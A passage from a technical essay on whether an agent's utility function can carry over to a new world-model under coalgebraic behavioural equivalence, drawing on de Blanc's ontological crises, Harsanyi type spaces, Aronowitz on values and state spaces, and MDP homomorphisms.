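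The lamp with two supply wires has the same structure. If we relabel the red wire "occupied" and the blue wire "empty", the equations don't change, and forgetting the room is a homomorphism for the same reason that forgetting the wire was. Ignoring the wires was convenient only because the agent didn't care about them.

The agent may even know who is in the room because it watched the person walk in. This doesn't help, since the behaviour map records only what the system would show from now on. We could give the agent a diary and treat its entries as outputs, so that a room with an entry about a person behaves differently from one without. But the utility would then depend on the diary entry instead of the person, and a forged entry would be worth as much as a true one, which is the same problem as in de Blanc's example of the thermometer in a cup of tepid water.

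### Should a difference count if no experiment could show it?

One can defend invariance by denying that such a difference should matter. In Newton's physics, the whole universe could be at rest in absolute space or drifting through it at a constant speed, and no measurement could distinguish the two. An agent that wanted the universe to be at absolute rest could never find out whether it had succeeded. When physicists gave up absolute space, few people would have thought this agent needed a replacement goal. An invariant utility does not include such a preference.

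The defence is persuasive here because nobody could detect the drift. But the person in the sealed room can tell whether they are alive. Behavioural equivalence is relative to one interface, which in the transfer theorem is the agent's, so two worlds can be equivalent for the agent even if the person could tell them apart. A principle of ignoring differences that nobody could detect would therefore not justify ignoring the person.

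Kosoy's rewards solve only part of the problem. Her Clippy can value paperclips behind a closed shutter because it could always open the shutter and look, but the sealed room has no shutter to open. Similar cases arise in real life, since a person who writes a will usually cares about what happens to the heirs after the writer's death, when the writer can observe nothing.

A lack of observations doesn't make belief about the room arbitrary either. *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, an essay on LessWrong, considers a photon sent into the empty space between superclusters of galaxies. The sender can never catch up with it, and if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, it will eventually be out of reach altogether. The essay rejects as "just not Bayesian" the rule that anything you can't see doesn't exist. A law that makes photons vanish once they are out of reach needs an extra clause,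 so a prior that favours simple laws gives it less weight. By the same reasoning, the person behind the wall is more likely to go on living than to disappear when the door closes.

Even a fairly strict test of meaning allows a distinction that behavioural equivalence erases, which helps answer the objection that talk about the photon is meaningless. *The Fabric of Real Things* discusses a criterion on which a statement must be about things the speaker can reach by tracing causal links in either direction. A spaceship that has crossed the cosmological horizon still counts, because the speaker saw the shipyard that built it. Likewise, the agent can refer to the person it saw walk in.

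The best argument for indifference is probably Kosoy's, that no agent can learn to earn a reward that depends on hidden differences. But this only limits what an agent can learn. Suppose the agent didn't see who went in and thinks the room is as likely to be occupied as empty. Waiting has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, and pulling the lever has a utility of 1, so it should wait. It should pull the lever only if it thinks the chance that someone is inside is below 1 in 10. It will never learn whether it chose well, but it still has a best choice, and its preferences violate no axiom of expected utility theory.

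To infer that an agent should not care about a difference it can never discover, we must assume that only differences an agent could discover are worth caring about. This is a claim about value, like the claim that only pleasure is good. It may be true, and it describes some agents, such as one that only wants light. But it doesn't follow from the mathematics of homomorphisms, and it conflicts with most people's concern for others.

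The transfer theorem requires agreement along every homomorphism, but category theory itself doesn't. *Categorical decision theory and global subjective expected utility representations* (Pivato, 2024) uses category theory to keep one agent's beliefs and utilities consistent across many decision problems. The maps in its framework include the analogies and symmetries that the agent perceives, and the utilities must respect those. An agent that saw no relevant analogy between an occupied room and an empty one could leave out the map from $P$ to $E$.

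If maps are left out, utilities can agree wherever they overlap and still not fit together. Pivato gives the example of an employee who will move to one of three divisions and always wants her performance review as late as possible. The divisions hold reviews from January to June, from May to October and from September to February. Her rankings agree on the months that two divisions share, but together they form a cycle, so no single ranking of the twelve months contains them all. Invariant utilities always fit together, because they all come from one function on the final coalgebra.

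### Players with the same beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists ran into a closely related problem that also involves a final coalgebra. When players are unsure of the payoffs in a game, each has beliefs about the payoffs, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end. In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi proposed summarising all this in a player's type, which determines a belief about the payoffs and the other players' types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Non-wellfounded Set Theory* notes that this notion is circular, because the other players' types involve beliefs about this player's type.

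Coalgebra handles this sort of circularity well. Moss and Viglizzo (2005), in *Harsanyi Type Spaces and Final Coalgebras Constructed from Satisfied Theories*, show that a space of types is a coalgebra. With two players, sets of types $T_1$ and $T_2$, and a set $\Theta$ of possible states of nature that fix the payoffs, the functor is

$$F(T_1, T_2) = (D(\Theta \times T_2),\ D(\Theta \times T_1))$$

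The step map assigns each type a belief about nature and the other player's type. Game theorists call the final coalgebra the universal type space. It contains every possible hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs exactly once, and a type's behaviour is its hierarchy. Theorists had treated types with the same hierarchy as indistinguishable. Moss and Viglizzo call this "the same ideology" as identifying points with the same behaviour.

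Their existence proof also applies to agents with large models, because it covers every functor on measurable spaces built from constants, products, disjoint unions and probability measures. De Blanc's functor is of this kind if the agent has finitely many actions, even when the states form a continuum. In the proof, each element of the final coalgebra is the set of all sentences of a formal language that hold at some point of some system. The language can express, for example, that the next state has some property with probability at least $p$. In the sealed room, no sentence of such a language holds of $P$ and not of $E$. *Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events* (Guarino, 2022) uses coalgebra similarly to construct a universal space for players who also have beliefs conditional on events.

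If hierarchies contain everything relevant, two types with the same hierarchy should have the same rational choices. Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, and Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, show that they may not. The smallest example comes from Dekel and colleagues. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and nature is in state $\theta$ or $\theta'$, which both players think equally likely. Player 2 gets 0 whatever happens. Player 1 gets:

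| | $\theta$, L | $\theta$, R | $\theta'$, L | $\theta'$, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

So U pays off if player 2's choice happens to fit the state, and D is safe.

In the simpler of two type spaces, each player has a single type. Player 2 can't see the state, so their choice between L and R is independent of it. Whatever player 2 does, U fits the state half the time and is worth 1/2, and player 1 should choose D.

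In the larger type space, each player has two types, $a$ and $b$. Player 1's type $a$ has these beliefs:

| | Player 2 is type $a$ | Player 2 is type $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| $\theta'$ | 1/6 | 1/3 |

For type $b$ the two columns swap, and player 2's beliefs about player 1 follow the same pattern. Each row adds up to 1/2, so every type thinks the states are equally likely, is certain that the other player does too, and so on up the hierarchy. The map that merges $a$ and $b$ into the single type of the simpler space is a homomorphism.

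But suppose player 1 is type $a$ and expects player 2 to choose L as type $a$ and R as type $b$. Then U succeeds with probability $1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3$, which beats 3/5. This expectation is reasonable because player 2 is indifferent between L and R. These choices are also part of an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses U as type $a$ and D as type $b$. Merging the types therefore removes a rational choice and lowers what player 1 can hope for from 2/3 to 3/5.

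The example in Ely and Pęski is more dramatic. Each player again has two equally likely types, but now the state is positive exactly when the types match, so neither player learns anything about the state from their own type. If both take risky actions, they get 1 each for choosing the same one in the positive state or opposite ones in the negative state, and lose 10 each otherwise. A safe action gives 0, and anyone who takes a risk while the other plays safe loses 10. If each type has its own risky action, the players coordinate perfectly. After merging the types, a risky action is worth at most $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4.5$, so the only rational choice is to play safe.

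Unlike the agent outside the sealed room, these players care only about their own payoffs. Invariance still fails because those payoffs depend on how the other player's action varies with the state. Belief hierarchies leave out the part of the types that makes this variation possible, so types that theorists had called redundant can affect payoffs.

### Two repairs

Ely and Pęski keep the standard of rational choice and enrich the observables. Their hierarchies start from what a player would believe about the state after learning the other player's type. In the smaller game, type $a$ would give $\theta$ probability 2/3 after learning that player 2 is type $a$, and 1/3 after learning that player 2 is type $b$, and these discoveries are equally likely. The single type of the simpler space has nothing to discover and stays at 1/2. The new hierarchies again form a universal type space, but for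 a functor in which probability distributions over states of nature take the place of the states themselves. For two-player games, Ely and Pęski prove that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game exactly when they have the same enriched hierarchy. (Rationalizable actions are best replies to some reasonable expectation about an opponent who is also choosing rationalizable actions.)

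Ely and Pęski chose how much detail to include in their hierarchies by first deciding that the hierarchies had to determine rationalizable actions, and then looking for observables that would do this. Including beliefs about the type labels themselves would have added too much detail. Labels mean nothing outside their own type space, so such hierarchies would give no way to compare types from different spaces. They would also separate types whose rational choices are the same in every game.

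Dekel and colleagues keep the ordinary hierarchies and change the standard of rational choice. Their standard lets player 1 expect player 2's action to vary with the state even when nothing in the type space could make it do so. Player 1 can then expect L whenever the state is $\theta$ and R whenever it is $\theta'$, so U is rationalizable in the simpler space too. They prove that under this standard, types with the same ordinary hierarchy have the same rationalizable actions.

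This has a drawback, which they illustrate with a betting game. Two players know only that two states are equally likely. Betting costs 1, and if both bet, one pays the other 3, with the state deciding who pays, so together they are sure to lose 2. Yet each may bet if they expect the other to bet only in the state where the other loses. The bet is then worth $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. If each player's action has to be independent of the state, neither should bet. Dekel and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that a model describes only a small part of the world, and that the solution concept should include correlations from outside the model. They add that a theorist who wants to study particular correlations needs a different concept.

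An agent in an ontological crisis has the same two options. It can add outputs to the functor until behaviour includes everything it cares about, which requires knowing what it cares about before choosing the functor. Or it can keep the functor and adjust its values until they are invariant. That adjustment is a modelling decision with known drawbacks for a theorist choosing a solution concept, but the agent outside the sealed room would have to stop caring about the person.

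### Does the state space come from the values?

Both options treat the states as separate from the values placed on them. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the two can't be so cleanly separated for people and similar agents. Her example is Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish home and became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the religious rules, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz considers this way of dividing up the options part of what Masha values.

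How Masha divides her options can affect what she chooses, even if her enjoyment of each dish stays the same. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that her enjoyment would be 5 for a spicy meat dish, 1 for a mild meat dish, 3 for a spicy dairy dish and 4 for a mild dairy dish, and that she judges a category by its average. If she asks "meat or dairy?", the averages are 3 and 3.5, so she chooses dairy. If she asks "spicy or mild?", they are 4 and 2.5, so she chooses something spicy. An agent that compared all four dishes would choose spicy meat however it sorted them, and Aronowitz accepts that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents.

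On the opposing view, rewards come first and the states follow from them. Bisimulation for decision processes with rewards fits this view because it never merges two states with different rewards. Aronowitz describes a broader version that scores a state space by the expected utility of the best plan one can make with it, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. A machine that has to escape from a hedge maze quickly may need only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges has to represent their height. Given the reward, the environment and the computation penalty, a designer can work out the best state space, which then reflects the machine's values but adds nothing to them.

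Aronowitz argues that human state spaces don't arise in this way. Her main evidence comes from experiments on how people divide what they see into events. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, and German speakers often don't. When French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, the French speakers were more likely to mark a change of direction. Habits like this come from language and upbringing, and current rewards would not predict them. She adds that rebuilding a state space whenever rewards changed would take a person a lot of effort, so we should expect some mismatch.

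The evidence supports the claim that current rewards don't determine the state space. It gives weaker support to the claim that the state space is part of valuing, since pressing a key when someone turns a corner doesn't obviously express a value. Aronowitz also doesn't know of any study that looks for traces of people's past values in their present state spaces, and Masha's case would need that kind of evidence. She argues that treating the older distinctions as part of valuing explains them best, because they vary with a person's history in an intelligible way and affect what the person does.

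In another of Aronowitz's cases, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single and double panes, which differ slightly in how dangerous they are to birds, and ignores the coating, which matters much more. On the reward picture, his values are right but his state space is badly chosen, and he should fix it. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent and thinks he could restore coherence by changing either his values or his state space. The reward picture seems more accurate about Hamza if he would be dismayed to learn what he had overlooked. Masha's case supports Aronowitz better, because Masha knows all the relevant facts and her old distinction still shapes her choices.

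If Aronowitz is right about Masha, an agent can lose some of its values even when its utility function transfers perfectly. Suppose Masha takes up a diet plan that sorts meals by protein and calories. She enjoys every dish as much as before, but she no longer asks whether dinner is meat or dairy. She has lost nothing on the reward picture, but on Aronowitz's account she has lost the last trace of her religious upbringing in her cooking, without ever deciding to give it up.

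## What has to be chosen before two systems can be said to behave alike?

Behavioural equivalence is always relative to a functor $F$, which determines which maps are homomorphisms and therefore which states are equivalent. Under the transfer theorem, a utility function can separate only the states that $F$ separates, but the theorem does not determine $F$. The presupposition objection is that whoever chooses $F$ therefore decides which distinctions a transferable utility can make.

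Researchers who use coalgebra acknowledge this choice. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) give a general theory of how to shrink a large model while keeping what matters for decisions. They begin by asking which aspects of a system's behaviour are "meant to be preserved", and the functor partly determines the answer.

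The choice is still useful, because the modeller makes it only once and it applies to every later model of the same type. How useful it is depends on how much it determines.

### Outputs

A Markov chain with no outputs is a coalgebra $c: S \to D(S)$. As with decision processes that have no outputs or rewards, the final coalgebra has a single element. The proof takes two lines:

1. A single point has only one probability distribution, so $D(1)$ has one element and the one-point set $1$ is a coalgebra of $D$ in exactly one way.
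2. Every set $S$ has exactly one map to $1$, and this map is a homomorphism because both routes from $S$ end in the one-element set $D(1)$.

For the functor $D$, all states of all Markov chains are behaviourally equivalent. For example, a chain might describe a patient who, if alive today, is alive tomorrow with probability 0.99, and who stays dead once dead. The states "alive" and "dead" are then behaviourally equivalent, so an invariant utility must assign the same value to both.

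A small change in the functor distinguishes the living patient from the dead one. In *Generic Trace Semantics via Coinduction*, Hasuo, Jacobs and Sokolova (2007) use subdistributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and treat the missing probability as the chance that the system gets stuck. If the modeller writes death as a state with no next day, the probabilities add up to 1 for the living patient and to 0 for the dead one. Homomorphisms preserve this total, so the states no longer behave alike. The medical facts are the same in both versions, which differ only in whether the modeller counts a process that has ended as stopping or as standing still.

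At the other extreme, the modeller can make the whole state the output. *Coalgebraic Quantum Computation* (2014) models a Markov chain on a set $X$ with the functor $F(Y) = D(X) \times Y$. The states become probability distributions over $X$, and the output of each state is the state itself. The behaviour of a starting state is then the sequence of distributions the chain passes through. Distinct starting states differ in the first entry, so no two behave alike and every utility on them is invariant.

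This does not help an agent in an ontological crisis, because the functor is now defined using the old states. A new model with states $X'$ is a coalgebra of this functor only if each new state is assigned a distribution over the old ones, and someone has to choose that assignment. It is a map from $X'$ to $D(X)$, the same type as the map $\phi$ that de Blanc had to search for. Transfer with full outputs therefore requires the translation it was supposed to provide, whereas transfer with no outputs is automatic but empty.

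Between the two extremes, adding outputs can separate states but never merge them. To see why, suppose that the modeller discards some information, for example by turning each pair $(\text{lit}, s)$ or $(\text{dark}, s)$ into plain $s$. Such a rule is a **natural transformation** from $F$ to $G$ if it works in the same way for all sets of states. In symbols, there is a map $\alpha_S: F(S) \to G(S)$ for each $S$, with $\alpha_T \circ F(h) = G(h) \circ \alpha_S$ for every map $h: S \to T$. It turns an $F$-coalgebra $c$ into the $G$-coalgebra $\alpha_S \circ c$ on the same states. If $h$ is a homomorphism from $c$ to $d$ for $F$, then

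$$G(h) \circ \alpha_S \circ c = \alpha_T \circ F(h) \circ c = \alpha_T \circ d \circ h$$

and $h$ is also a homomorphism for $G$. States that behaved alike before therefore still do. *Distribution Bisimilarity via the Power of Convex Algebras* (2017) gives the general principle, which covers any change of type that leaves the states and the homomorphisms as they were. For the lamp, dropping the light from the functor merges on and off, and with them every state of every one-button device.

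### Newman's objection to Russell

A similar problem came up in the philosophy of science in the 1920s. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing.

Two systems have the same structure, in Russell's sense, if their members can be paired off so that related members of one correspond to related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people and a diagram that has a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. The diagram has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people. But if we know the structure and not the relation, we know very little. Suppose we number four chairs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The relation that holds from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3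 to 0 gives them the structure of the ratchet wheel in the lamp. Any four objects have a relation like this, so if we know only that some relation gives the chairs this structure, we know only that there are four of them. By the same argument, if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know at most how many things the world contains.

Newman's problem is less serious for a coalgebra than for Russell's world, because a coalgebra has a specific step map rather than just some map. But the problem returns if the agent leaves the meaning of the outputs open. Suppose the agent knows how the ratchet turns, and knows that some assignment of lit and dark to its four positions makes it behave like the lamp. Two assignments do this, one with positions 0 and 2 lit and the other with positions 1 and 3 lit. An agent that wants light gives utility 1 to the lit positions,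 so its utilities depend on which assignment it uses, and the structure gives no reason to prefer either.

Russell's structure fixed the number of things in Newman's world because it required a one-to-one pairing. Equivalence between Markov chains without outputs doesn't fix even the number of states, because a homomorphism can merge them. A chain with two states is therefore equivalent to one with two million.

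Newman considered two ways out for Russell. One was to count only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. He objected with an example of four events named $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, with $a$ linked to each of the others. A relation defined only by listing the three pairs is fictitious. But "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs and is not fictitious in this sense, though it is obviously of no interest to physics.

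The other option was to count only important relations. Newman objected that we would have to compare the importance of relations knowing only which things they relate, and that there is no criterion for doing so. He concluded that Russell had to accept that we directly know at least one relation between unperceived events, such as closeness in space and time.

In the coalgebraic argument, the agent's sensors provide this directly known relation. The outputs lit and dark tie both models to the same experience. If the agent also used its values as the criterion of importance that Russell lacked, keeping only the outputs that matter to its goals, those values would determine which states are equivalent. Equivalence then couldn't also be an independent guide to what the agent should value.

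### Labels on the moves

De Blanc's corridor of four cells has two labelled moves and three outputs. Suppose now that the modeller records less. The only outputs are "end" and "middle", and the moves have no labels, so the model lists the cells that the agent could step into without saying which step leads where. The functor is $\{\text{end}, \text{middle}\} \times P_{\text{fin}}(S)$, and the step map is

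$$1 \mapsto (\text{end}, \{1,2\}), \quad 2 \mapsto (\text{middle}, \{1,3\}), \quad 3 \mapsto (\text{middle}, \{2,4\}), \quad 4 \mapsto (\text{end}, \{3,4\})$$

Reflecting the corridor, which sends cell $i$ to cell $5 - i$, preserves all of this. Cell 1 shows "end" and leads to cells 1 and 2. Its mirror image, cell 4, also shows "end" and leads to cells 4 and 3, which are the mirror images of 1 and 2. The reflection is a homomorphism from the corridor to itself, so the two end cells are behaviourally equivalent, and so are the two middle cells. The agent's goal gives utility 1 to cell 4 and 0 to cell 1, so the goal is not invariant and the theorem no longer applies to it.

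Restoring either the move labels or the separate outputs for left and right is enough to tell the ends apart. With labelled moves, a step right from cell 4 leaves the agent at an end, while a step right from cell 1 takes it to the middle. The same step separates cells 2 and 3. If the moves stay unlabelled but the outputs are "left end", "middle" and "right end", cells 1 and 4 show different outputs from the start. Cells 2 and 3 also differ, because only cell 2 can lead to the left end in one move.

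| Outputs | Moves | Cells that behave alike | Is "right end" invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left, right | All four | No |
| End, middle | Unlabelled | 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | No |
| End, middle | Left, right | None | Yes |
| Left end, middle, right end | Unlabelled | None | Yes |

The mirror symmetry would also mislead an approximate method. If the agent has only the poorer interface when it discovers the fifth cell, a map that sends the new left end to the old right end preserves behaviour just as well as the sensible map. A search like de Blanc's, started from random values, would be equally likely to send the agent to either end.

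Labels can affect whether two systems behave alike because a behaviour includes an output for every input sequence. *Bisimilar States in Uncertain Structures* (2023) gives the same description of behaviours for Mealy machines, which produce an output with each input. Without labels there are no input sequences, and the model includes only the places the agent might end up.

This presupposes that "left" names the same move in both models. Suppose someone may have crossed the wires to the agent's motors. If the outputs are "end" and "middle", cell 4 of the corridor with crossed wires behaves exactly like cell 1 of the original, because the command "right" now moves the agent left. Zhang and colleagues treat such a change as an action translation, a function from one set of actions to another that leaves the states unchanged. If the agent may translate its moves before comparing two models,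 the two ends of the corridor again count as behaving alike.

The agent's own policy can also make the labels disappear. Zhang and colleagues show that fixing a policy turns an environment that accepts actions into a chain that runs by itself, and that this change is a natural transformation, so it can only merge states. Suppose the agent in the corridor with the outputs "end" and "middle" chooses each step by tossing a coin. From each of the four cells, the next output is equally likely to be "end" or "middle". The two ends therefore behave alike for this agent, even though its moves have labels. Before comparing two corridors, someone has to decide whether behaviour covers everything the agent could do or only what it will do.

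### When a choice happens

On one train line, every train stops at both the beach and the city, and a passenger gets off at one of them. On another line, one train stops only at the beach and another only in the city, and a passenger boards one of them. Let $a$ stand for boarding, $b$ for getting off at the beach and $c$ for getting off in the city. Computer scientists write the first line as $a(b+c)$ and the second as $ab + ac$, where the plus sign marks an open choice.

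The two lines are not bisimilar. On the first, boarding leads to a state from which both $b$ and $c$ are possible. On the second, it leads either to a state from which only $b$ is possible or to one from which only $c$ is, and neither matches the state on the first line. But the possible journeys on both lines are $ab$ and $ac$. Such a sequence of actions is called a trace, so the two lines are trace-equivalent.

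It would be natural to say that coalgebra favours bisimilarity, and that the agent should therefore treat the two lines as different. Hasuo and colleagues show that both notions come from final coalgebras. Their systems have a step map of the form

$$X \to T(F(X)), \qquad T = P, \quad F(X) = 1 + A \times X$$

Here $T$ is the type of branching, which is nondeterministic choice among a set of options, and $F$ is the type of a single transition, which either ends the process successfully or performs an action from $A$ and moves to a next state. For bisimilarity, one uses the functor $TF$ on ordinary sets and functions, with finitely many options at each step so that a final coalgebra exists.

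For traces, one keeps the same step map but changes the category. In the **Kleisli category** of $T$, the objects are still sets, but an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ is a function that gives each element of $X$ a set of elements of $Y$. Branching is now part of what an arrow is, and the functor is only $F$. To follow one arrow with another, one collects all the results in a single set, so that a choice between $\{x, y\}$ and $\{z\}$ becomes the set $\{x, y, z\}$. This flattening erases the point at which the choice happened. Hasuo and colleagues prove that the final coalgebra is then the set of finite words over $A$. The unique homomorphism sends each state to the set $\text{tr}(x)$ of words it can produce, which satisfies two rules:

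- the empty word is in $\text{tr}(x)$ exactly when $x$ can end successfully;
- the word $a\sigma$ is in $\text{tr}(x)$ exactly when $x$ can perform $a$ and reach some $y$ with $\sigma$ in $\text{tr}(y)$.

Both railway lines get the set $\{ab, ac\}$. The facts about the trains and the one-step map are the same as before, and only the category has changed.

The change affects utility as well. If an agent gives the word $ab$ utility 1 and $ac$ utility 0, each line receives the set $\{0, 1\}$ instead of a single number. The agent needs a further rule, such as taking the best or the worst case, and any such rule has to treat the two lines alike.

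The construction also covers only finite words. An agent that walks up and down a corridor for ever never ends successfully, so the construction assigns the empty set to every cell of every such corridor, and all these cells count as behaving alike. In one of the paper's probabilistic examples, the probabilities of the finite words add up to 2/3, because with probability 1/3 the system repeats an action for ever.

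*The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) compares eleven notions of equivalence between processes. The longer version, *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, distinguishes fifteen for processes with finitely many options at each step. Trace equivalence is at the coarse end of the spectrum and bisimilarity is at the fine end. Van Glabbeek motivates several of the notions with experiments in which an observer presses buttons on a machine and watches how it reacts.

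One of the notions in between, failures equivalence, also takes into account which actions a process may refuse. It distinguishes the two railway lines, because a passenger on the second line may try to get off at the beach and find that the train doesn't stop there. It does not distinguish $a(bc + bd)$ from $abc + abd$. Let $a$ be boarding, $b$ a lunch stop, and $c$ and $d$ two destinations. The driver chooses the destination at lunch in the first process and before departure in the second. No passenger could detect the difference by trying to get off, yet the processes are not bisimilar. The two lamps that settle by a coin toss at different presses differ in the same way, except that chance decides instead of a driver.

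Whether it matters that a choice stays open depends on who makes it and on what they learn in the meantime. Suppose that the passenger wants to reach the beach:

- If the passenger can't tell the two trains on the second line apart, the first line guarantees the beach and the second doesn't.
- If the passenger can tell them apart and learns nothing on board, the lines are equally good, since the passenger can just as well choose on the platform.
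- If the passenger will hear a weather forecast on board, the first line is better again. Say that good and bad weather are equally likely, that the beach is worth 1 in good weather and 0 in bad, and that the city is always worth 0.6. On the first line the passenger can wait for the forecast and expects $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. On the second, the passenger has to commit on the platform and expects 0.6 at best.

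Traces are enough for a historian who only has the record of completed journeys. The functor $P$ gives the set of options, but not whether the agent, another person or nobody in particular makes the choice. The modeller has to know this to pick an equivalence from the spectrum. An agent that picks trace equivalence can no longer put any value on keeping its options open.

### Rewards inside the functor or outside it

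The last choice concerns value directly. The modeller can include rewards in the functor, or leave them out.

*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes rewards in its functor, $F(X) = D(X \times R)^A$, where $R$ is the set of possible rewards and $A$ the set of actions. Each action leads to a random pair of a next state and a reward. Homomorphisms then preserve rewards, and therefore the value of every policy. This sounds like the right guarantee for an agent in an ontological crisis.

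The older notion of a homomorphism between Markov decision processes, which Ravindran and Barto introduced in 2001, shows what the guarantee costs. They adapted it from the theory of finite automata, as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts. A **Markov decision process homomorphism** consists of a map $f$ on states and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ on actions. It has to satisfy two equations:

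$$\bar{R}(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)$$

$$\bar{P}(u \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s':\, f(s') = u} P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The bars mark the rewards and transition probabilities of the target process. The second equation requires the probability of moving to a target state to equal the sum of the probabilities of moving to the states merged into it. If both equations hold, the optimal value of $s$ equals that of $f(s)$. This is Ravindran and Barto's theorem of optimal value equivalence, which *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) restates. A good policy for the smaller process also gives a good policy for the larger one. Where several actions in $s$ correspond to the same action in $f(s)$, Ravindran and Barto divide that action's probability equally among them.

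The maps $g_s$ let the two processes use different action labels. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), the definition reduces to ordinary bisimulation if every action must keep its label. Zhang and colleagues prefer to separate the state map from the action maps, treating the state map as a coalgebra homomorphism and the action maps as an adapter between interfaces.

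Suppose de Blanc's corridor gives a reward of 1 per step at either end. We can fold it in half, so that cells 1 and 4 become a state $E$, cells 2 and 3 become a state $M$, and the moves become "outwards" and "inwards". Left means outwards in cells 1 and 2, and right means outwards in cells 3 and 4. Both equations hold. With a discount factor of 0.9, $E$ has value $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and $M$ has value $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, as do the original cells they represent. The best policy in $M$ is to go outwards, which means left from cell 2 and right from cell 3.

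If only the right end gives a reward, the first equation fails, because cells 1 and 4 now have different rewards and can't both map to $E$. So the rewards determine whether the two ends count as the same state. The definition should work this way if the aim is to shrink a model whose rewards are known. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) likewise looks for a "reward-respecting" partition of the process. Zhang and colleagues explain that bisimulations for decision processes often require rewards or values to match so that the agent will choose the same actions in both models.

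An agent in an ontological crisis can't check the first equation for a map $f$ from $O_1$ to $O_0$, because it would need the rewards of $O_1$, which it doesn't have. The same problem arises with the metrics that compare two decision processes.

The agent could instead use the equation as a definition and give every new state the reward of its image under $f$. But then the equation holds for every $f$ that satisfies the condition on transitions, so it can't rule out any of them. Suppose the new model is an exact copy of the old four-cell corridor. The old model gives a reward of 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, and neither model has any other outputs. The condition on transitions holds for the map that keeps every cell in its place, and also for the map that reflects the corridor and swaps the left and right actions. Both maps are perfect homomorphisms, but the first puts the reward at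 the right end of the new corridor and the second puts it at the left end.

Requiring only that values match doesn't avoid the problem. With a discount factor of 0.5, a state that gives a reward of 1 now and none later has the same value as one that gives a reward of 2 at the next step and none before or after. Zhang and colleagues note that value equivalence may merge states like these, which bisimilarity distinguishes. An agent that needs only a score could accept this, but it can't compute the values of new states without their rewards.

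If the modeller leaves the rewards out of the functor, the agent can compute equivalence without knowing them, but the theorem then carries over only invariant utilities. In the corridor with the outputs "end" and "middle" and unlabelled moves, an invariant utility must value both ends equally, so an agent in cell 2 that had wanted the right end will now be content to step left. Adding the reward to the functor would fix this for the old model, but the agent would then need the reward in the new model too.

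The agent escapes the dilemma in one case, when its reward is a function of the environment's output. Zhang and colleagues' example of reward aggregation uses such a function, $h: O \to \mathbb{R}$. A new model predicts outputs, so it also gives rewards, and the agent doesn't need a homomorphism, a behavioural distance or a search. De Blanc's example is of this kind. His agent sees three outputs, and its goal is the function that gives 1 to "right end" and 0 to the other two. In the corridor with five cells, this function gives 1 to the fifth cell and 0 to the rest, as the search did. All three outputs already occur in the old corridor, so no other function of the current output agrees with the old utility.

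The escape works only because the modeller gave the agent a different reading at each end. If both ends gave the same reading, no function of the output would express the goal. Even with three readings, no function of the output expresses the wish to stand in old cell 3, because cells 2 and 3 give the same reading.

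## Can the interface be fixed without deciding what matters?

The modeller who gave de Blanc's agent a different reading at each end of the corridor could deny having decided anything about value. The agent's body came with a sensor that has three readings and a motor that has two commands. De Blanc and Kosoy both fix the interface this way. On this view, the interface is a fact about hardware that an engineer can check without knowing the agent's goals.

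The reply holds as long as the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. A wire that carried "right end" before the crisis still carries it afterwards, whatever the agent now thinks a corridor is. But agents get new cameras and lose old ones, and de Blanc leaves open the case where sensors and motors are replaced.

### A colour camera for a greyscale one

An agent watches a railway signal through a greyscale camera with two readings, black and grey. Its functor is $F(S) = \{\text{black}, \text{grey}\} \times S$. In its old model the signal has two states, dark and shining, which alternate, and the agent gives shining utility 1 and dark utility 0. Then an engineer fits a colour camera with the readings black, red and green, so the functor becomes $G(S) = \{\text{black}, \text{red}, \text{green}\} \times S$. With this camera the agent learns that the signal has four states:

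$$c(1) = (\text{black}, 2), \quad c(2) = (\text{red}, 3), \quad c(3) = (\text{black}, 4), \quad c(4) = (\text{green}, 1)$$

The two models are now coalgebras of different functors, so homomorphisms between them aren't even defined. What the agent needs is a natural transformation $\alpha$ from the new functor to the old one. Here $\alpha$ leaves black alone and turns red and green into grey. Following $c$ with $\alpha$ gives a model of the old type:

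$$1 \mapsto (\text{black}, 2), \quad 2 \mapsto (\text{grey}, 3), \quad 3 \mapsto (\text{black}, 4), \quad 4 \mapsto (\text{grey}, 1)$$

States 2 and 4 now behave like the old state "shining", and states 1 and 3 behave like "dark". The agent assigns utility 1 to a red or green signal and 0 to a black one.

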